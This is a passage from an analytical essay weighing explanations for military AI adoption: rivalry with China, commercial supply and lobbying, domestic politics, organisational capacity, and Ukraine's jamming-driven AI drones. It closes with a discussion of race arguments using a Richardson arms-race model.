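China's internal planning papers from before late 2014 would be the most useful evidence on whether China reacted to the Third Offset. If the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had already approved a large expansion of military AI, the Third Offset did not cause it. If the commission added the programmes afterwards and its secret papers cited the Third Offset, that would be strong evidence of a reaction. Later papers might also show whether AlphaGo changed any decisions or only gave officers an example to use in their articles.

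Comparing officials' public and secret writing would also help. If Chinese budget requests cover American AI in as much detail as the journals do, fear of the United States is probably a real motive. If the requests are mostly about jobs, suppliers and prestige, the journal articles are better understood as persuasion.

CSET's finding that Chinese experts overestimate American AI suggests another test. If Chinese intelligence agencies ever lowered their estimates of American AI, cuts to Chinese programmes soon afterwards would suggest that the programmes were a response to the United States. If the programmes continued unchanged, as the Manhattan Project did after the Americans learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, they had probably acquired other purposes.

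For the United States, the key papers are the classified annexes to Hegseth's memo and the intelligence assessments available to its drafters. They could show why he set a target of deploying new models within 30 days. Officials may have chosen it because they believed the PLA was almost as fast, or because AI companies were releasing models so often that the department's own were soon out of date. Drafts that considered a slower schedule would be especially valuable if they recorded how officials thought China would respond.

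## Commercial technology, companies and domestic politics

American technology companies develop most advanced AI for civilian customers before any army uses it. According to the supply-push explanation, armed forces adopt AI mainly because companies have built it and want to sell it. This explanation combines the technological imperative with one part of the domestic-structure explanation, the influence of firms. If it is right, the pace of adoption depends much more on product releases, sales efforts and domestic politics than on a rival's purchases.

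### How a commercial model reaches the military

Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, reached the US military in several steps:

1. In 2018 the Pentagon admitted that its information systems were too disjointed for its growing use of AI, and announced plans to rent computing from commercial providers. In 2022 it awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a contract worth up to $9 billion.
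2. Anthropic gained its first foothold in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud business, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026).
3. Working with Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir, Anthropic put Claude on classified networks, before any other company had done so with a leading AI model.
4. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a $200 million Pentagon contract.
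5. The military used Claude in its attack on Venezuela in January 2026, and the next month to analyse intelligence and identify targets in Iran.

Much of this history comes from *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that wants stricter oversight of military AI. Toh and Ayoub trace the Pentagon's interest in such models to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2024 the Pentagon set up an office to bring the models into weapons development, command, intelligence and administration, and the four contracts followed a year later.

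These dates fit the supply-push explanation but are weak evidence for it. No army can adopt a technology before it exists, so adoption would have followed ChatGPT whatever the cause. The delay is more informative. The Pentagon signed the four contracts more than two and a half years after ChatGPT came out, so something besides the technology must have affected the timing.

The companies caused part of the delay. Tech Policy Press' *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* reports that several of them relaxed their limits on military use after Donald Trump's return to office. Within six weeks of his election victory in November 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon announced partnerships with defence technology companies. They had probably begun negotiating some of these deals before the vote. Still, in a statistical test, a change in companies' willingness to sell could easily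 look like a change in government demand.

Sometimes an army acquires a company's AI without any military official deciding to adopt it, and so without reacting to anyone. Software firms build on each other's products, so an army may use Claude inside another company's application without knowing it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how hard it can be for contractors to list where they use Anthropic's products.

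### Expertise against control

Governments that depend on private experts have a problem, which Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, set out as a theory. If a government leaves companies free, it gets better technology but has less say over what they build and who uses it. If it imposes strict rules or does the work itself, it gains control but loses some of the companies' expertise. Johansen and Kruck argue that a government's choice depends on how fast technology is changing and how intense its rivalry with other powers is. They apply this to American policy on autonomous weapons:

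| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate technological change | Government and companies build expertise together (1990s) | Government builds up its own expertise (mid to late 2010s) |
| Strong technological change | Government relies on companies and largely lets them regulate themselves (2000s to mid-2010s) | Government relies on companies but regulates them strictly (early 2020s) |

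In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI was advancing slowly. Between 2000 and 2010 the yearly number of AI patents worldwide almost tripled, and companies took the lead in research. By 2015 the ratio of US to Chinese defence spending had fallen to 3.7, from about seven in 2010, and the Pentagon tried to strengthen its own research. In the early 2020s AI advanced rapidly and the rivalry with China remained strong. The US government bought more from companies, but it also tightened its testing of drones, barred its agencies from buying Chinese ones and restricted chip exports.

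Johansen and Kruck reject party politics as an explanation for these changes. The hands-off approach began under George W. Bush, a Republican, and continued under Barack Obama, a Democrat. The attempt to build expertise inside the government began in Obama's second term and peaked under Trump. Johansen and Kruck also doubt that business interests were decisive, partly because the chip restrictions hurt American companies.

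The theory fits the history less neatly than the table suggests. Johansen and Kruck classify technological change in the mid to late 2010s as moderate, partly because the number of patents levelled off. Yet Chinese officers treated AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol as a breakthrough. Johansen and Kruck also count the Third Offset, announced in late 2014, as evidence of a turn towards government control, but count an office created in 2015 to buy commercial technology as evidence of the earlier, hands-off approach. Because the theory covers only four periods, a few debatable classifications matter a great deal.

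Even if the theory is correct, it explains how the United States controls its suppliers, not how much AI its armed forces adopt. It also does not support a pure supply-push explanation, because rivalry is one of the two causes in the theory.

### Contracts, lobbying and jobs

Toh and Ayoub find that Palantir and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance systems, have increased their defence revenue faster than most other large contractors. Anduril's rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025. The two companies together still received only about 0.2 percent of the 2025 defence budget, but they spend heavily on lobbying for their size:

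| Company | Defence revenue, 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |

The last column exaggerates the difference in effort, because Palantir also lobbies as a supplier to immigration authorities, and even a small lobbying operation has fixed costs. Lobbying also can't explain much of Anduril's growth by itself, since the company's defence revenue grew 34-fold in six years while its lobbying only tripled between 2020 and 2025. Growth may also have caused some of the lobbying, because a company with more government business has more reason to lobby.

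People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for the Army's buying strategy. He promised to give up his Anduril stock and stay out of most decisions affecting the company. Executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab joined the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels to advise on AI. In 2024, the Watson Institute at Brown University counted at least fifty former officials working in venture capital and private equity.

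The clearest case of companies shaping policy is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021. But Congress had created the commission to strengthen American leadership in AI, so many legislators probably wanted similar measures anyway.

A failed Army project is better evidence of momentum inside the government. In 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that add digital information to what soldiers see. Microsoft did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army moved the contract to Anduril instead of ending the project. The Army may still have needed the headsets, but the domestic-structure explanation would lead us to expect such persistence even without a Chinese advance.

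### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack targets without human intervention (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all business with it. Officials later narrowed that ban to contractors' defence work.

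The military was using Claude in its operations against Iran at the time. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that even starting to replace Claude would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Hegseth had allowed six months for the removal, but a memo of 2 April moved the deadline to 29 September. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory ordered its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September.

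On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the government measures before her as unlawful punishment of Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the official record behind them "slim". The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A week later, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said the company was still a supply-chain risk.

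The government had relied on two legal designations, and Lin's ruling covered only one. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude a security risk. By 20 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). That day 17 former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, urged the appeals court to rehear the case. In late October the designation was still in force and the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case.

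If the Pentagon had been reacting only to China, we would expect it to have protected its access to a leading AI model it was already using in a war. In January it had told its commanders that moving too slowly was the greater danger. It could have accepted Anthropic's two limits, or waited to confront the company until it had a replacement. Instead it spent almost eight months removing the model.

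Defenders of the action-reaction model can reasonably reply that a military preparing to fight China may not want to depend on a supplier that can forbid some uses of its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations. The reply is more convincing for autonomous weapons, which China might also build, than for the surveillance of Americans. It also poorly explains Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated civilian business with Anthropic.

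The Pentagon may have lost little capability, since it could turn to other companies' models. The government was more flexible where Anthropic's technology was especially valuable. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum that allowed a waiver for Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model used by the National Security Agency.

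The dispute also seems to have sped up some purchases. The American Bazaar reports that EdgeRunner AI, a small company, had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and received it within weeks of Washington's break with Anthropic. The company benefits from appearing to be in demand, but if its account is right, the dispute did more to speed up this contract than rivalry with China had over the previous year.

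A simple supply-push explanation doesn't fit the dispute well either, because Anthropic refused to sell some uses of its product and the Pentagon gave up the product when it could have kept it. The domestic-structure explanation fits best, because the result depended on a struggle between a company, officials and judges. Johansen and Kruck's theory also fits, since it predicts that a government under pressure from both a rival and fast-changing technology will try to discipline the companies whose expertise it needs.

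### Sovereignty outside the two largest powers

The Pentagon worried about depending on an American company, but many other governments depend on foreign ones. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that this dependence is pushing more countries to develop their own AI. Governments fear that foreign suppliers could leave them vulnerable as international relations worsen. Some are willing to pay more or accept less mature technology to reduce that risk. The European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine are all developing industries for AI with civilian and military uses.

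A government that builds its own AI for this reason is responding to other states, but not necessarily to their weapons, and the state it worries about may be an ally. For example, a European army that replaced an American model with a European one would be guarding against losing access, not trying to match American forces. In a Richardson model, this motive would belong in the constant term rather than the reaction coefficient.

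Governments also hope that defence spending will help their civilian industries. Bego notes that Silicon Valley grew out of military contracts, and suggests that smaller countries could gain from similar spillovers. A government hoping for these spillovers would have a reason to fund military AI even if no rival had any.

Private investment in defence companies is rising quickly. By some estimates, American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion from venture capital funds between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego attributes the rise largely to the promise of high government spending and to interest in how AI performs in war. Investors may therefore be following governments rather than creating a supply push.

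Bego also suggests that large American technology companies will have more reason to seek military contracts if civilian sales disappoint. They spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and some investors doubt that they will earn enough from it. If military adoption rose after civilian demand fell, without a new technical breakthrough, that would be good evidence that companies' need for customers was driving adoption. Bego acknowledges that her forecasts are speculative.

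### Do military ties explain AI leadership?

Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra reverse the supply-push explanation and credit governments with their countries' success in AI. Their recent study, summarised in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, compares the United States and China by giving each a yes-or-no score on five conditions: regulatory policy, government investment, private sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign semiconductors. They concluded that government investment and military integration mattered most for leadership in AI.

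Comparing the United States and China cannot show that the conditions they share caused their success, because both are leaders. Both also have nuclear weapons and very large populations, and the same reasoning would make those decisive too. The comparison can still rule out a condition as necessary if one leader lacks it. For example, the researchers score the United States as dependent on foreign chips and China as less dependent, so neither dependence nor independence can be necessary.

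Five yes-or-no conditions produce 32 possible combinations, and the study covers only two. The researchers would need to include countries that do not lead in AI to test their conclusion. If some of those countries also had heavy government investment and close military ties, these two conditions would not be enough to make a country a leader. The researchers say future work should include the European Union, Japan and India.

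Military integration may also result from leadership in AI. The four $200 million contracts of July 2025 total $800 million, less than 0.3 percent of what the large technology companies spent on infrastructure that year. The companies had already built leading models when they received them. Government money mattered more at earlier stages. Military research programmes contributed to the technology behind Google search and Apple's Siri, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund the work that led to modern AI.

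### Public support

Voters could restrain military AI or encourage it. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, which had the least support in every country.

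In one survey, people who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use. This belief was the strongest predictor, followed by support for military force in general. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, so perceived threats mattered too. The results suggest that civilian experience of AI may make military adoption politically easier, but the survey measured opinions at one moment, not whether governments act on them.

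### Rivalry as the reason budgets open

Companies can sell AI to armed forces only if governments are willing to pay, and rivalry may make them willing. Toh and Ayoub, who document the companies' influence in detail, also write that fear of falling behind in an AI arms race is driving the Pentagon's overhaul of its buying rules. The companies encourage that fear. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that the West "has empirically lost deterrence" against China because of too much regulation and bureaucracy. His argument would persuade fewer officials if they were not already worried about China.

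Commercial supply and rivalry may multiply each other's effects. Suppose better products alone would make military AI adoption four times as large, and greater fear of a rival alone would make it 1.5 times as large. If these effects multiply, the two together would make it six times as large. Neither cause has a fixed share of the increase, because the effect of each depends on the other. Most of the change over time could come from better products, even if there might be little adoption without rivalry.

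A lasting fear of China may sustain American spending on military AI, but Chinese restraint would probably reduce that spending quickly only if American spending rises and falls with Chinese adoption.

Researchers could test whether the Pentagon is reacting to China by comparing it with civilian agencies, which buy many of the same AI models. Suppose civilian agencies usually start using a new model 12 months after its release and the military starts after nine. If China then reveals a new military AI system, and the military's delay falls to five months while the civilian delay stays at 12, the military is probably reacting to China. If both delays fall by four months, easier buying rules or better products are more likely explanations. Researchers should compare changes in the delays rather than their lengths, because security checks may slow the military regardless of what China does.

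Researchers could also compare the United States with states that have no close military rival, after allowing for wealth and technical skill. A lasting improvement in US-China relations would provide another test. If American purchases from Palantir, Anduril and the AI companies still grew as fast afterwards, the companies' products and political influence would probably be enough to sustain those purchases.

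## War experience and the capacity to change

An army can take years to adopt AI even if it fears its rival and companies are ready to supply the technology. It has to train people, write new procedures and settle which branches will lose money and influence. If these tasks are the slowest part of adoption, the pace depends more on the army itself than on what its rival does.

### Adoption-capacity theory

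Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the studies of armed drones, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces adopt a major innovation early and others late or never. According to the theory, an innovation spreads faster if it costs less money and requires less organisational change. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) adapts the theory to AI.

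The financial requirement depends on the price of the equipment and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Purely military technology is harder for other states to copy, so the first state to have it keeps its advantage longer. The organisational requirement is high if an innovation changes what a force sees as its main task, or if it threatens the status of a leading group, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

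The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it expected carrier aircraft to spot targets for them. The Japanese and American navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Horowitz notes that leading armed forces often struggle with this kind of organisational change, because it is hard to argue for reform in a force that thinks it is already ahead.

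The theory is easier to apply to particular uses of AI than to AI as a whole:

| | Document analysis | Autonomous strike drones |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly commercial models and rented computing | Low cost per small drone, but a constant need for batteries, chips and replacements |
| Organisational change | Analysts need training and a way to catch errors, but keep their role | New units, tactics, airspace control and rules on the use of force |
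| Groups that may lose status | Few | Pilots and others whose careers depend on crewed weapons |
| Expected spread | Fast, including to states with modest budgets | Slower and more uneven |

American targeting is close to document analysis, since software sorts images and reports for people who already did that work. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites an official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If these figures are right, analysis no longer limited the number of strikes. The figures don't show whether the software chose the right targets.

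Limited capacity can also hide a reaction. Suppose an army can create ten drone units a year. Its rival fields 50, so the army decides to create 50 too. If the rival then fields 100, the army may double its goal, but it still creates only ten a year. A researcher who compares annual changes would find no response, even though the army would have created none of the units without the rival.

But anyone can explain slow adoption afterwards by saying that the army lacked capacity. A fair test of the theory needs a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on the speed of adoption, such as the number of training places or the usual time for approving new equipment.

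### Barriers inside the US military

Steckler's study, which the Carnegie Endowment published in August 2026, uses autonomous drones to examine what slows the American military down. He drew on his own service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups:

| Barrier | Example |
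|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best image-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre warned that too many drones would take away from crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one attack drone, one for the aircraft and one for its munition |
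| Political obstacles | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone to pay for a better one |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer said that avoiding Chinese components made drones 100 times as expensive to build |
| Testing and evaluation | A robotic helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 |
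| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen delayed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Oversight | In Afghanistan in the late 2010s, pilots sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

The Army faced several of these barriers at once with the Shadow drone. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that paired drones with Apache helicopters raised its mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this by placing Shadows under helicopter units. But the Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and some units left theirs at home when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme for about a decade. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing.

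Adoption-capacity theory predicts this sort of failure, because the Army treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots and never reconsidered the pilots' role. The failure also shows that adoption can be a poor measure of progress, since a count of units equipped with Shadows would have made the Army appear to be moving ahead.

Replicator is a better test of whether rivalry determines the pace of adoption, because the Pentagon had a rival in mind, a deadline and a target of several thousand drones. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Officials had avoided creating a separate budget for Replicator to move faster, so the money came through the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. Units also received no new doctrine for using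 the drones.

Steckler's examples show that the barriers exist, but not how much delay each one causes. He studied one country and chose one of the hardest uses of AI, so office software is probably easier to adopt than his results suggest. He argues that China has done more to speed the spread of technology through its forces, but he did not test that claim in his interviews.

He expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove the political and bureaucratic barriers first, and cultural resistance somewhat later. Shortages of batteries, rare earths and simple chips would remain, along with some technical problems and the work of fitting new systems into units. Smaller wars may not have the same effect. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, although commanders had urgently requested them.

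### Motives and obstacles in 25 countries

A volume of 25 country studies, covering defence AI as it stood in late 2023 and early 2024, sorts the countries by motive. Some want military AI because of particular opponents. These include the United States and China, which are responding to each other, as well as Russia, Ukraine, Israel, India and Iran. France, Italy and Denmark mainly fear falling behind. Other countries see AI chiefly as a way to get more out of the forces they have. The groups overlap, and Taiwan belongs to all three.

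Even between declared rivals, influence can run mostly one way. Turkey drives much of Greece's thinking on military AI, while Turkey increasingly follows its own foreign policy and industrial ambitions. Öcal and Yildirim found the opposite for total military spending, where Turkey adjusted and Greece did not.

States without a close rival adopt military AI too. Spain's security strategy mentions China, but NATO and European Union initiatives seem to influence Spain's military AI more. Some of the Netherlands' military AI comes built into weapons it buys from the United States or Israel. Many countries copy American organisations and concepts so that their forces can work with American forces.

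This is evidence against the idea that states adopt military AI only if they have a nearby rival. It is weaker evidence against the action-reaction model, because 14 of the 25 countries belong to NATO, and Russia threatens some of their allies even if it doesn't threaten them directly. The studies also don't compare how fast the countries adopted AI. Annual spending on it ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars in some countries to nearly $5 billion in the United States, and the countries counted it differently.

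Countries differ less in the obstacles they face in adopting military AI than in their motives for adopting it. Armed forces have too little usable data and too few skilled people, and their experiments seldom become regular programmes. Canada's military organisation was so divided that it could hardly use AI properly. Digital skill outside the armed forces does not solve the problem. Estonia leads in online government, but its conservative military concentrated on more immediate needs. In Taiwan, commercial technology companies and the defence industry worked separately, which kept civilian talent away from the armed forces.

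Most of the 25 countries were using AI to improve what they already did. That requires less organisational change than adopting a new way of fighting, so we would expect it early on under Horowitz's theory. It would also be a sensible choice for any army unsure of what the technology can do.

### Jamming and self-guiding drones

The war between Russia and Ukraine has produced a much faster sequence of actions and reactions. The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* recounts that Ukraine received GPS-guided American Excalibur shells in March 2022. A year later, the shells suddenly began to miss because of Russian jamming, which overloads a receiver with noise or false signals.

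Jamming also affects first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that jammers cut the link to the pilot as the drone approaches its target, and that drones and jammers have been in a technological race since 2023.

One solution is to let the drone finish the flight alone. The pilot selects a target, the software records what it looks like, and the drone keeps steering towards it after losing the signal. Russia and Ukraine were both working on this by mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Russia began using it in the Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of that year. In February 2024 a Ukrainian minister said that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and in March Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones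 with the same ability.

The software was unreliable. In a video from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both countries put more effort into a simpler solution, connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect. The Association of Old Crows, an electronic warfare association, reports that Russia fielded these drones first, in spring 2024, and that Ukraine followed shortly after.

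AI-guided drones remained rare for some time. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The institute found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using them on a large scale by June 2025, although Russia had just begun serial production of a self-guiding drone called the Tyuvik.

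Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that by November 2025, heavier jamming had forced Ukrainian pilots to rely on AI inside the drone. One pilot said that a strike from 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without it. In October 2026, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using one company's AI-guided drone and that Russia was also deploying AI-guided drones. People still do most of the flying. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) describes drones that pilots fly by hand until a neural network steers the last stretch, and UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator.

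CSIS reports that AI navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so Ukrainian forces need one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. According to Steckler, one Ukrainian guidance module costs $300. If a drone costs $500 without the module and the success rate rises from 15 to 75 percent with it, the cost of each successful strike falls from about $3,300 to $1,100. An army facing heavy jamming would want that saving even if its enemy had no AI.

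The reported effects may be overstated. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies, some of which sell the technology. It counts a strike as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Jamming also makes hits hard to confirm. One company had sold more than 15,000 copies of its targeting software, but in a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, its chief operating officer cited only three tanks that its systems had "definitely" destroyed.

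Reports also conflict on how well the technology works. CSIS puts the average range for recognising targets in combat at one kilometre. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said, after almost two years of tests, that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. It had better results with fixed-wing drones, so the CSIS average may combine very different aircraft.

This is clearly action and reaction, with some responses coming within months. But the drones were mainly a response to jammers, not to the enemy's AI, so comparing the number of AI-guided drones on each side could miss much of this interaction. Ukraine also automated because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to keep them out of direct combat. CSIS lists market conditions and Chinese export controls among the other influences on Ukraine's technology.

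Armies at war learn about each other in ways that rivals at peace, such as the United States and China, cannot. A Ukrainian unit knows within hours if its drones have stopped working, and Russian engineers can take apart the ones that crash. The United States and China have to guess how their systems would perform against each other, and may not find out for decades.

Even in this war, the pace of adoption depended on more than need. Ukraine was short of money, computing power and AI specialists, and the institute thought the Kremlin's growing control over volunteer developers might slow Russia down. Fibre-optic cable and AI guidance solved the same problem, but cable spread first because it was simpler.

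### Whether the lessons reach armies at peace

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that wars such as the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI, and that this feeds arms racing between the great powers and makes war between them more likely. It describes the evidence as strong only for the first claim. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Russia has used Iranian Shahed drones in Ukraine, and Iran has applied the lessons to systems it later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

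The paper gives several reasons to doubt the second step. Cheap drones may help defenders more than attackers, which would make war less attractive. Countries may also be modernising in parallel, and much of their investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any one war.

Some lessons have reached the United States. An American company, SpektreWorks, copied the Shahed to make an attack drone called LUCAS. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the United States was using the drone in combat less than a year later. In the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, a Ukrainian company with a British partner beat its American competitors by more than ten points on a 100-point scale.

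Skills are harder to import. Soldiers in Ukraine told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, but the US Army's new course for small attack drones lasts three weeks. AI could narrow this gap, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use some self-guiding systems in 30 minutes to a day. Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that the software has not removed the need for skill.

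*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article from the US Army War College, compares how Western governments, Russia and China buy military AI. Western governments put testing, legal compliance and oversight first, and often take five to ten years to field a system. Russia sends less polished weapons to the front and improves them after use. Ruzic says that China combines advanced civilian technology with fast military decisions, and that America's adversaries adapt in six to 18 months.

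Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that other countries could not reproduce without a comparable war. Donors pay for equipment within days, engineers work beside combat units, and the public accepts risks it would reject in peacetime. Steckler reports that Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Ruzic thinks armies at peace could still copy some practices, such as placing engineers with units or paying companies for results in combat.

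His distinction between the whole system and its parts is convincing, but his comparison of speeds is less so. He compares the five to ten years a Western programme takes from concept to deployment with the six to 18 months an adversary takes to adapt, which may only mean improving an existing weapon. His evidence for Russian success includes a Lancet hit rate of 77.7 percent, which is Russia's own claim. He infers the Chinese model from policies, exercises and military writing, and no recent war has shown whether it works.

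Governments outside the war are trying to learn from it. Ruzic quotes a British defence minister who called Ukraine "a laboratory for war" and wanted to cut procurement times from six years to two. If the United States and China both buy more drones after studying Ukraine, they may be responding to the war rather than to each other. A similar rise in drone purchases by countries that studied the war but have no close rival would support that explanation.

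### Motive and pace

The cases suggest that rivalry may motivate states to adopt military AI, while their capacity to change determines how quickly they do so. The best support comes from states that had a strong motive but adopted slowly. Replicator fell far short of its target although American leaders were worried about China. Taiwan faces one of the most serious threats of any state and has an advanced technology industry, but the separation between its technology companies and its defence industry hindered adoption.

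LUCAS also fits the capacity explanation. The Pentagon struggled with Replicator but fielded this new drone quickly when a small company could copy a proven design and the Pentagon needed only one modest contract. The war with Iran may also have sped up its deployment, so capacity was probably not the only difference.

Spain's case shows that allies, as well as rivals, can give a state a motive to adopt. Ukraine is a more serious problem for the claim, because the threat changed its capacity as well as its motive. Its leaders resisted first FPV drones and later fibre-optic ones, but accepted them when the alternative was losing territory. This agrees with Hariri and Wingender's finding that states at war tended to adopt weapons sooner. A sufficiently dangerous rival can therefore affect the pace of adoption by forcing an army to reform.

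The claim is more plausible for states at peace, where officials can fear a rival and still protect their own branch's budget. It would be weakened if the Pentagon fielded drones much faster within months of a Chinese advance, without first changing how it trains, tests or buys. It would also be weakened if armies with similar capacity consistently adopted AI faster when they had a dangerous neighbour.

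## What the evidence does to race arguments about AI

A race argument, the claim that a country must speed up AI or fall behind a rival, depends on four premises:

- The rival will advance whatever we do.
- Our speed does not hasten the rival.
- The rival would not return our restraint.
- A lead brings lasting advantage.

Tests of whether countries react to each other's military AI provide direct evidence on whether moving faster speeds up a rival and whether the rival would match restraint. They provide only partial evidence on whether the rival will advance anyway. China will almost certainly have more military AI in 2035 than it has today, because commercial models keep improving and even countries without a close rival, such as Spain, are adopting them. But if the United States moved more slowly, China might have less than it otherwise would, or have it later. Estimates of how strongly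 countries react to each other cannot settle how much a lead is worth.

People who make race arguments often say that China is racing to beat the United States, but that a faster United States would not speed China up. Both can be true only if China is responding to something other than the pace of American AI, such as American aircraft carriers or the dispute over Taiwan. Some critics of racing say instead that China is racing only because the United States is. That requires China to react strongly to the United States, and most tests for such a reaction with earlier weapons did not find one.

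Richardson's model uses the same coefficient for a government's response to a rival's increases and to its cuts. Real governments may match increases but ignore cuts. If so, a country gains little by speeding up and nothing by slowing down. Harold Brown's remark that the Soviet Union built whether the United States built or cut is consistent with this pattern, but it is equally consistent with a government that ignores its rival altogether. Jakobsen and Halvorsen found that neighbours' military budgets also fall together, which suggests that governments sometimes respond to cuts too.

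### What one side's restraint achieves

Suppose two countries, A and B, have a = b = 0.4 and constants of 10, and have settled at their resting point. B then changes its constant, either to zero because it gives up its own reasons for arming, or to 20 because it decides to race. In both cases, B still reacts to A as before.

| Reaction coefficients (k and l) | A's level at first | A's level if B's constant falls to 0 | A's level if B's constant rises to 20 | B's lead after the rise |
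|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.05 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 31.7 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

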